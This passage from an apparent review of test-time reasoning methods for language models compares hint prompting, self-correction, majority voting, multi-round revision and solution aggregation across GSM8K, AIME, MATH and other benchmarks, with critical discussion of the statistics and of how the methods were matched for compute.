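An appendix repeats the comparison with a later release of GPT-3.5 and with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral. Voting over CoT remained competitive, but for some models and datasets accuracy levelled off higher with another style of prompt. A different prompt can change the model's most common answer, which more samples cannot do. A hint method should therefore have to beat a vote over the best plain prompt for the model, which may not be CoT.

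### Hints and voting on newer GPT models

Pal and colleagues ran a larger comparison while testing their method, Hint Marginalization, which weights each hint by its probability. They used whole test sets and matched the methods by number of calls. CoT and Progressive-Hint Prompting each ran once per question with greedy decoding. The other three methods had about 40 calls per question.

| Model | Test | CoT | Progressive-Hint | Vote over CoT | Vote with progressive hints | Hint Marginalization |
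|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 78.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 86.4% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 91.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AQuA | 58.3% | 59.1% | 69.3% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AQuA | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AQuA | 78.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 84.3% | 84.6% |

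On GSM8K, a single run with hints gained 5.0, 5.0 and 1.7 points over CoT. It matched a 40-sample vote on GPT-3.5 Turbo and beat one by 2.9 points on GPT-4 Turbo, using a fraction of the compute. This is good evidence for hints when the compute budget is small, and it conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues.

A poor starting prompt may explain part of it. GPT-4 Turbo's 86.4% with few-shot CoT is low. Huang and colleagues got 91.5% from a single call to a release of GPT-4 Turbo with no solved examples, about the same as the 91.4% with hints. Huang's group used only 200 questions, and the two groups may have used different releases. But if the CoT examples lowered the model's accuracy, most of the 40 samples could contain the same mistakes, which voting would not remove but switching to the hint prompt might.

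#### Adding hints to a vote

Hints helped less when answers were chosen by vote. Across three models and six datasets, voting with progressive hints scored lower than plain voting in ten of the 18 cases, the same in four and higher in four. Most differences were below one point, but on AQuA, hints lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 5.1 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 3.1. Pal and colleagues suggest that a hint such as "The answer is close to a)" makes little sense for a multiple-choice question. Voting with hints also has fewer answers to count, because each run of Progressive-Hint Prompting takes at least two calls, so 40 calls give at most 20 votes.

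#### Hint Marginalization at an equal number of calls

Hint Marginalization scored higher than plain voting in 15 of the 18 cases, tied in two and scored lower in one. Its largest gains were 4.3 and 6.1 points, on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. In one problem, Erin has $6 to spend on ice cream scoops that cost $1.50 each, with a free scoop for every two she buys. She can get 6 scoops, but a vote over 40 samples from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a wrong answer. Hint Marginalization also started with a wrong answer, but reached 6 after one round of hints.

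Pal and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in accuracy in 14 of the 18 cases. That count deserves little weight because it includes a 0.2-point lead on SVAMP (two questions in 1,000), which would not be significant in any ordinary paired test on individual questions. The two large gains on GSM8K are several standard errors in size, so their significance doesn't depend on the choice of test.

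Better examples in the hint prompt cannot easily explain all of those gains. Voting with progressive hints also switches to a hint prompt, yet Hint Marginalization beat it on GSM8K by 2.3 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo. Weighting many hints seems to make better use of the calls than following one line of answers at a time.

The advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, progressive hints gained 0.2 points over CoT and plain voting gained 8.4. Hint Marginalization scored 2.7 points below the vote. On MATH with GPT-4o-mini, progressive hints gained 0.7 to 2.0 points depending on the topic, and voting gained 2.2 to 9.6. Hint Marginalization was within 0.2 points of the vote on four of the seven topics and 0.6 to 1.9 points below it on the other three. A version that started from progressive-hint answers beat the vote on five topics, by up to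 1.9 points.

Pal and colleagues also claim a "comparable token cost" but report no token counts. Hint Marginalization puts each distinct answer into its own copy of the full prompt, so it uses more input tokens than a vote with the same number of calls. The number of extra tokens depends on how many different answers the model gives.

In the paper's measurements of GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, the next answer was wrong 1.8% of the time after a right hint (a retention rate of 0.982) and right 31.6% of the time after a wrong hint (a correction rate of 0.316). At these rates, the accuracy of repeated hinting would approach 94.6%. Hint Marginalization also scored 94.6%, but the match may be a coincidence, because the rates come from progressive-hint runs and average over easy and hard questions.

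### Self-correction with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested a related procedure in which the model answers, reviews its answer and then answers again. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this, but they used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds, both with and without the key. CommonSenseQA, which Wang and colleagues call CSQA, tests everyday knowledge with five-option questions.

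| Model | Test | First answer | Corrected, with the key | Corrected twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If the answer key had been used only to identify wrong answers for random guessing, GPT-3.5 would have scored 87.9% on CommonSenseQA, almost as much as the 89.7% it got by reviewing its work. Suppose it had replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the other four options, then guessed again among the remaining three if the first guess was wrong. On average, this would have corrected half of the wrong answers.

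Without the key, accuracy fell for every model on both tests. Huang and colleagues explain that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right. Wang and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-4 to judge answers to GSM8K questions. It accepted 99.2% of the right answers but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones.

#### How far this applies to hint loops

The published hint methods stop when two answers agree, which requires no answer key, so this criticism does not apply to their reported gains. The prompts also differ. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies there are some, while Progressive-Hint Prompting suggests that the earlier answer is close to correct. Self-Hint's instruction to check for errors and revise the plan is more like Huang and colleagues' prompt, which failed.

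"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. Hint loops also generate several responses per question, so they too should be compared with voting over the same number of responses.

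They also warn that the revision prompt may contain instructions that the first prompt should have had. In one published test, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised the share of concepts it included from 44.0% to 67.0%. The first prompt had not clearly said to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first attempt included 81.8%, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%. Self-Hint prompting has a similar flaw, because its advice to pay attention to comprehension and reasoning appears only in the revision prompt.

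#### The reply

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) object that the prompts pushed models to change good answers and that a high temperature added random changes. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say where to find a snake in tall grass. It switched from the right option, a field, to a tropical forest when told to find problems, but kept the field when asked to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate.

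With neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, correction raised the average over all questions by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4, 0.9 for Mistral-7B and 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompts from Huang and colleagues at the same temperature, it lowered GPT-4's average by 8.6 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 11.7. The wording of the prompts therefore matters a great deal. Zero temperature alone does not prevent a loss, since Huang and colleagues had already used it for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2, and accuracy still fell.

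On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained only four questions, GPT-4 one of 200 and Mistral-7B about fifteen. GPT-3.5 even gained slightly more there with the supposedly biased prompts. In a further test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained much more, rising from 74.5% to 88.6%. However, the 3-billion version scored 85.2% on its first attempt, so the larger model's first prompt probably had some problem that a second request corrected.

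More importantly for hint loops, Liu and colleagues compare the corrected answer with the model's own first answer. Their procedure has three stages. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, a vote over three samples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on GSM8K by 5.8 points. Neutral prompts can stop self-correction from making answers worse, but these results give no reason to prefer self-correction to voting.

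### Repeated revision against independent attempts

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the argument of Wang and colleagues with proper statistics. The trial used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH. Mirzaei measured how many tokens each method generated and compared the method with a vote over sampled solutions that used the same number of tokens, rather than setting one budget for all methods. Mirzaei sampled 16 solutions per question once, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to estimate the vote's accuracy at any budget.

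No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. All ten involved methods that make the model inspect its own output. At 7 billion parameters, two methods that make the model criticize or reflect on its answer and then rewrite it scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting with the same compute. They scored lower even though compute was measured only in generated tokens, which favors them because it ignores the earlier text they put back into the prompt.

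Mirzaei did not test progressive hints, which don't involve asking the model for criticism. The rewriting methods are closer to Self-Hint prompting. With 150 questions, the standard errors were 1.3 to 3.2 points, so the trial could have missed a gain of one or two points.

One of the methods, Reflexion, retries only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every first answer correct, so Reflexion never retried and was equivalent to a single attempt. Hint loops can also be nearly equivalent to a single attempt when the second answer always repeats the first. An average close to two calls per question is a sign of this.

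Recent comparisons on other models mostly favor independent attempts too. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts did better than successive revisions for the same number of solutions. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports that independent attempts raised coverage, the chance that at least one answer is right, much more than revisions did for the same number of generated tokens.

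*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite. On five open models and three benchmarks, successive refinement beat independent voting in 95.6% of the configurations. But the paper matches the methods by token limits, such as three successive steps against three separate chains, each with at most 4,096 tokens, and the methods may use different amounts within those limits. If a step reaches its limit, a refinement prompt that says to continue the analysis could let the model finish, while an independent chain that reaches its limit stays incomplete. Each refinement step also has to process the earlier reasoning as input.

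Revision may also work better with a different stopping rule. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On most benchmarks it matched or beat a vote over 20 samples with 2 to 12 times fewer tokens. This is some evidence for making successive attempts, but not for stopping whenever two answers agree. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) identifies repeated answers, which it calls attractors, as a common failure of sequential methods, and a hint loop stops when an answer repeats.

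## Trials on models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model already does much of what a hint loop was meant to prompt. Within one long output, it tries an approach, reconsiders it, checks the result and sometimes starts again. Another round can raise accuracy only if the model then catches errors it missed in its earlier checks.

Models that reason before they answer still miss errors. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, compares the first answer a model favors in its reasoning with its final answer. On 68 puzzles where two Qwen models both first favored a wrong answer, one model corrected 4 (6%) and the other 10 (15%). The rates may be higher in mathematics, where a result is easier to check than the reading of a picture.

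No published trial seems to have tested Progressive-Hint, Self-Hint or Hint-before-Solving Prompting in its original form on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from trials, mostly on models from 2025, of simpler procedures that feed an earlier answer or solution back to the model.

*From Harm to Help* tested five smaller reasoning models by placing DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to similar problems before each question. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35 points. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points. The models tended to copy steps that suited the example but not the question. The solved examples in Progressive-Hint Prompting are much shorter, but they could lower a reasoning model's accuracy in the same way, which is a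 good reason to simplify the prompt.

### Multi-round Thinking

*Think Twice* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-round Thinking, a method of this kind for reasoning models. Each new prompt repeats the question, gives the model's previous answer and ends with "please re-answer". It leaves out all earlier answers and the reasoning behind the previous one. Unlike Progressive-Hint Prompting, the method uses no solved examples, does not suggest that the previous answer is nearly right and runs for a fixed number of rounds. On a programming problem, the answer is a whole program, so the hint contains far more than a number would.

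The table gives accuracy in per cent. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and the three "Distill" models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Round | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
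| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 82.0 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 1 | 80.3 | 97.2 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 2 | 82.1 | 97.8 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 3 | 82.8 | 97.8 | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 83.1 | 97.7 | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1 | 72.0 | 96.0 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2 | 75.1 | 96.3 | 61.3 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 56.9 | 93.4 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2 | 58.4 | 93.9 | 49.4 | 36.7 |
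| AM-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1 | 72.8 | 96.2 | 62.3 | 58.3 |
| AM-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2 | 76.7 | 97.2 | 62.8 | 60.2 |

Accuracy rose from the first round to the second in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and test, and stayed the same in the other. Averaged over the four tests, each model gained between 1.0 and 1.8 points. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, so a second round seems to improve accuracy slightly, even for models that check themselves.

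The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so DeepSeek-R1's gain of 2.3 points is less than one problem. The gain can be a fraction of a problem because Tian and colleagues drew 32 answers to each, or 960 in all. About 765 were right in the first round and 787 in the second. All 22 extra right answers could come from a single problem that the model solved 10 times out of 32 in the first round and every time in the second. Drawing many answers makes the average for these 30 problems fairly precise, with a standard error of at most 1.3 points in each round, but that average is weak evidence of how the method would do on 30 others.

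Some of the gain may also come from unfinished first attempts. Each output was limited to 32,768 tokens, and QwQ-32B's first answers to AIME problems averaged 13,566 tokens. A second round would let the model finish any attempt that hit the limit.

#### The missing vote

Tian and colleagues mention majority voting as an alternative but do not test it, although they could have done so with almost no extra computation, using the 32 first-round answers they already had for each AIME problem. The omission matters little for the two-round results, because a vote over two samples is no better on average than one sample. It matters more for QwQ-32B's score of 83.1% after four rounds, which took an average of 40,459 output tokens per AIME problem, about as many as three independent first attempts. A fair comparison would therefore be with a vote over three attempts. On older models, such votes usually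 did at least as well as repeated revision.

The team also tried to train the AM model to correct earlier mistakes. They had DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems in repeated rounds until it got them right, then trained the AM model on about 100,000 of the resulting examples. After this training, the AM model averaged 73.5% in the second round, compared with 74.2% without it.

### Why later answers are shorter

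QwQ-32B's output got shorter each round, from an average of 10,097 tokens over the four tests in the first round to 7,348, 6,825 and 6,550 in the next three. On AIME, it also used fewer words that suggest hesitation. Its average count of "but" fell from 68 in the first round to 45 in the second, and its count of "wait" fell from 68 to 51.

Tian and colleagues take this as a sign of growing confidence. But the model may instead be relying on the answer in the prompt and checking it briefly rather than solving the problem again. That would also make the output shorter and less hesitant.

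The cases in which the model was wrong both times help to distinguish these readings. In those cases, "but" fell from 145 to 107 and "wait" from 131 to 111, so the model's reasoning became more decisive while its answers stayed wrong, and if this reflects confidence, the confidence was misplaced. But the model did not simply copy the supplied answer, since its output grew longer when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and it wrote "wait" more often when it corrected a mistake. It seems to reason more when it departs from the supplied answer than when it accepts it, whether or not the new answer is better.

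The paper also links larger accuracy gains to larger cuts in output length, but the later rounds don't fit this pattern. Between the second and third rounds, QwQ-32B's average accuracy rose by 0.3 points and its output shrank by 524 tokens. Between the third and fourth, accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but the output shrank by only 275 tokens.

A second study of DeepSeek-R1 fits the reliance interpretation better. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 grades each response against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. The model may then revise its response over several turns or decide that it is finished. After the first turn, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by 69.7%. In one published example about throwing balls into boxes, it first tried several approaches, but by the third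 turn it was mostly confirming that its existing solution was consistent.

The first revision turned 1.4% of the judgments from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. These must be judgments of single criteria, since only 8.1% of the model's first responses met a whole checklist. On that reading, the retention rate was about 94% and the correction rate was under 3%, which is far too low for revision to improve the results. However, a prompt that lets the model declare itself finished encourages the model to approve its earlier answer more than "please re-answer" does, so this may happen less often with Multi-round Thinking.

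### Making one answer longer

Another way to get a reasoning model to reconsider is to replace its end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait" whenever the marker appears, then let the model continue. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) applied this repeatedly to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

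As the number of tokens increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell in every combination of model and test. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% when it stopped by itself after an average of 385 tokens. It scored 87.3% with about 1,100 tokens and 70.3% with about 16,000.

#### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain is an illusion, because longer reasoning makes the model's answers more varied without making them better. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward for being close to the right one. If d is the distance between the centers of the two curves and v is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

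1/√(2πv) · exp(−d² / 2v)

The expected reward is largest when v, the sum of the variances of the answers and the reward curve, equals d², where d is the distance from the model's typical answer to the right one. Suppose d is 3 and the reward curve has a variance of 1. A model that always gives the same answer has an expected reward of 0.004. If its answers have a variance of 8, the expected reward rises to 0.081, because some of them land near the right one. If the variance is 99, most answers are far off and the expected reward drops to 0.038. For a model whose typical answer is close to right, any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

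To see whether real answers behave this way, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. On GSM8K, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Entropy then reached 3.0 and accuracy fell to 78.3%, compared with 83.2% when the model stopped by itself.

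The measurements fit the explanation but do not establish it. A model that loses track of the problem after thousands of unwanted tokens would also give more varied and less accurate answers, so the length alone could cause both. Mathematical answers also do not lie on a line where being close earns credit. "Illusion" is a strong word for a rise of 5 points, which is a real gain to anyone who needs right answers. However, such a gain need not mean better reasoning, and this is the useful part of the argument.

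With the same budget of 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, a vote over independent attempts raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points, while repeated "Wait" prompts lowered it by almost 12. At 385 tokens per attempt, that budget allows about 40 attempts. The study covers only small models, and a model that stops after 385 tokens does unusually little reasoning before any "Wait" prompt is added.

#### How far "Wait" resembles an answer hint

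"Wait" and Multi-round Thinking both make the model continue after it has reached an answer. But "Wait" contains no answer, leaves the earlier reasoning in view and suggests that something is wrong with it, so it is closer to "Are you sure?" than to "the answer is near to 78". Multi-round Thinking removes the earlier reasoning and makes the model start again, which may help it abandon a bad approach. The drop at 16,000 tokens is therefore a reason to avoid forcing one line of reasoning to continue for too long, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a second round with an answer hint.

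Reasoning whose length is forced should also be distinguished from reasoning whose length the model sets itself. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' longer answers are less often right, perhaps because they begin with flawed reasoning from which the model struggles to recover. A hard question can both lengthen the reasoning and lower accuracy, so QwQ-32B's shorter later answers are not in themselves a sign of better reasoning.

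### Outside mathematics

Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, turned a detective board game into a reasoning test with 11 cases and 37 questions. The case texts are sold only in print, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A model reads the case in stages and answers in its own words. Scores range from 0 to 3 and are higher for solving the case early. With the simple prompt, the model answers directly, and with the discussion prompt, it writes an analysis first. The revision prompt then gives the model its own reasoning and answers to criticize before it gives its final answers.

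| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.45 | 2.10 |
| Discussion | 1.60 | 2.02 |
| Revision | 1.50 | 2.18 |

Revision scored higher than the simple prompt by 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and by 0.08 for GPT-5, the only reasoning model of the two. Leelawat and Griffin treat differences below 0.17 as unlikely to be meaningful. That threshold is somewhat strict for comparing prompts, because most of it reflects the choice of questions, which was the same for every prompt. But scores also varied by about 0.08 from run to run, as much as GPT-5 gained. A small benefit from revision is still possible, but the test rules out a large one.

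The results were similar on the checklist problems, which are a larger sample. Over five turns without outside help, the share of problems on which the model met every criterion rose from 27.5% to 29.1% for GPT-5, from 29.5% to 31.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 18.7% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.1. It fell from 19.5% to 18.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. All four models started below 30%, so high starting scores cannot explain the small gains. On the law problems, though, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

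Lee and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lay in finding the faults. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, it reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. The checklist is an external hint, but the score shows that the model could fix many faults once it knew what to look for.

Reasoning training may help a little with unaided revision. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 1.6 points over the five turns, while the version that reasons first gained 1.4. Zhang also found that a single revision raised the scores of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b from 82.5% to 84.1% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ and Phi-4-reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3% on a test of inferring causes from correlations. Zhang cautions that these trials do not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

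#### Where the model can check its answer

The kind of task explains part of the variation. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed and revised their own answers on several benchmarks. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the first three tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the last. Satisfiability problems ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many subjects.

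| Test | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong to right, share of all | Right to wrong, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On satisfiability problems, where a proposed solution is easy to check, the model corrected every error and kept every correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, it changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on a fifth of the questions, but the changes almost cancelled out. The percentages are consistent with a set of 161 questions, which would make the net gain two questions.

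Weaker models often gained more. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7% on satisfiability and from 13.5% to 20.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, though some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from merely switching options, as on AQuA. Revision can also lower scores when no answer is clearly right. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

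Stav and colleagues compare two or three model calls with a single call and leave a comparison with voting to later work. Their results therefore show where reconsidering an answer helps, but not whether voting or another method would make better use of the same number of calls. There seems to be no comparable trial in medicine of answer feedback on current reasoning models.

### Feeding back several earlier solutions

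The largest gains come from methods that feed more than the latest answer back to the model. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) start with 16 independent solutions. They draw random groups of four, ask the model to write an improved solution from each group, and repeat this with the new set of 16. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.8% with one call and 59.3% with this method, which used about 160 calls.

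A fairer comparison used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. HMMT is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge.

| Test | One attempt | Revising one solution, 10 calls | Vote, 160 calls | Aggregation, 160 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
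| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

Aggregation beat an equally large vote by 4.9 and 12.6 points on the two competitions and lost to it by 0.8 points on the multiple-choice test. Its input was also much longer, since every prompt after the first round contained four full solutions. On HMMT, revising a single solution also beat the vote, even though it used a sixteenth as many calls. On problems this hard for the model, its most common answer is probably often wrong, which limits how accurate any vote can be.

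Adding a second earlier solution to the prompt helped more than adding a third or fourth. With two solutions, the model can find where its attempts disagree and reuse correct steps from an attempt that reached a wrong answer, which it cannot do when the hint is only an answer. In one printed example, only one of four solutions included the fact that a divisor ending in 1 cannot be even, and the combined solution used that fact to shorten the search.

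*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) reports gains on OpenAI's reasoning models with a method that carries knowledge from earlier attempts into later ones. On programming problems, o4-mini rose from 63.5% in its first round to 73.9%, and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. These final scores beat recursive aggregation by 3.5 and 2.2 points. On AIME 2025, both models in the trial solved all 30 problems when the method ran for 64 rounds with a running vote.

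Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and had human experts grade the solutions. Longer reasoning, more parallel attempts and more rounds of revision each raised accuracy up to a point, and combining them raised it further. With five trials per problem, a single solution changes the average by 6.7 percentage points, so the points at which the gains stopped are only rough estimates.

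Comparisons that fix the number of starting samples can also overstate the benefit of refinement. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH-500 after refining its samples, against 29.6% for a baseline that chose among eight samples. The refined runs used more compute, and the paper states that it did not test voting with the same compute budget.

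## Experiments that plant right, wrong and borrowed hints

When experimenters choose the hints instead of letting the model write them, they can give both right and wrong hints on the same questions and see how closely the model follows each.

### Swapping the first answers

Zheng and colleagues ran a simple version of this with text-davinci-003, taking first answers from one kind of prompt and using them as hints in a follow-up prompt built on another kind. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The standard prompt's examples contain answers without reasoning.

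| Source of the first answers | First answers alone | Standard follow-up | CoT follow-up | Complex CoT follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.9% | 16.0% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| CoT | 56.1% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| Complex CoT | 67.0% | 60.3% | 62.6% | 71.6% |

With the standard follow-up prompt, the final score rose from 16.0% to 50.2% when the first answers came from CoT and to 60.3% when they came from Complex CoT. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the hint matters a great deal. But the CoT and Complex CoT answers had scored 56.1% and 67.0% before being used as hints. The improvement came from those answers, and the follow-up round lowered their scores by 5.9 and 6.7 points.

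The model must have copied most of these hints, since it scores only 16% with the standard prompt alone. It kept 90% of the right Complex CoT answers if it corrected none of the wrong ones, and 82% if it corrected 16% of them.

With the Complex CoT follow-up, the model relied on the hints much less. When the hints came from the standard prompt, 84% of them were wrong, yet the model scored 65.5%, only 1.5 points below Complex CoT without hints. It must have corrected at least 59% of the wrong answers. Poor hints from the same prompt lowered scores more on AQuA, from 48.8% without hints to 35.4%, and on MultiArith, from 94.8% to 80.1%. MultiArith has easy questions with numerical answers, so neither difficulty nor a multiple-choice format fully explains when bad hints do harm.

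### Hints from a stronger model

When Fu and colleagues replaced the models' own hints with GPT-4's in the two-stage version of Hint-before-Solving Prompting, accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points across four models and six datasets. The gain was 15.0 points on GSM8K but only 2.8 on the yes/no questions of StrategyQA.

| Model | GSM8K, own hints | GSM8K, GPT-4's hints | Share of errors removed | Difference over six datasets |
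|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 39.0% | 21% | +12.8 |
| Llama-2 13B | 36.5% | 56.4% | 31% | +9.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 54.3% | 68.2% | 30% | +7.7 |
| Mixtral | 69.8% | 79.5% | 32% | +5.7 |

Fu and colleagues attribute weaker models' larger gains to their difficulty writing useful hints themselves. On GSM8K, however, the weakest model removed the smallest share of its errors, so the larger gains come partly from having more errors to fix.

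They also argue that good hints help a model use knowledge it already has. In their example, Llama-2 70B failed a calculus question until a hint mentioned that f″(x) denotes the second derivative. The model may well have known how to differentiate and needed only a reminder of the notation, in which case the hint elicited existing knowledge.

A typical hint for a word problem names the quantities to combine and the order of the operations. Working these out is often the hardest part of the problem, and GPT-4 had already done it, leaving the weaker model to carry out the plan. The 15-point gain on GSM8K therefore reflects both ability that the hint elicited and information that GPT-4 supplied, and the trial cannot separate the two.

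A weaker model can write better hints than a stronger one. In *Automatic Generation of Question Hints for Mathematics Problems using Large Language Models*, Tonga and Clement had models act as teacher and student, and Llama-3-8B did better overall as a teacher than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved substantially as a student, especially at low temperatures. Results with borrowed hints depend on both the hint writer and the solver, so changing the writer could change which solver performs better.

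### Planted answers in four tests

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) planted right and wrong answers in prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 100 questions from each of AIME, MATH-500, GSM-Hard (school word problems with large numbers) and UniADILR, a logic test in which the model picks the statements that together imply a conclusion. None of the four tests is multiple-choice.

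One style of hint attributed the "definitive answer" to the user's professor, and the other presented it as restricted data that someone had forgotten to delete. The table gives accuracy when the hint stated the answer outright.

| Model | Test | No hint | Right, professor | Right, restricted | Wrong, professor | Wrong, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AIME | 17.5% | 47.9% | 70.8% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
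| GPT-4o | GSM-Hard | 67.7% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 78.6% | 86.0% | 90.8% | 75.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | UniADILR | 34.4% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 33.0% | 37.9% |
| Gemini | AIME | 68.5% | 94.4% | 92.5% | 62.9% | 61.1% |
| Gemini | GSM-Hard | 68.0% | 89.4% | 87.1% | 44.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini | MATH-500 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 100% | 87.7% | 94.4% |
| Gemini | UniADILR | 41.3% | 77.3% | 87.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

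Right hints raised accuracy in every case, and raised it most where the model was weak. GPT-4o still missed 29% of AIME questions even when the prompt contained the answer, so it did not simply copy the hint. Wrong hints did little harm to GPT-4o, except in the restricted style on AIME. They hurt Gemini more, particularly on GSM-Hard.

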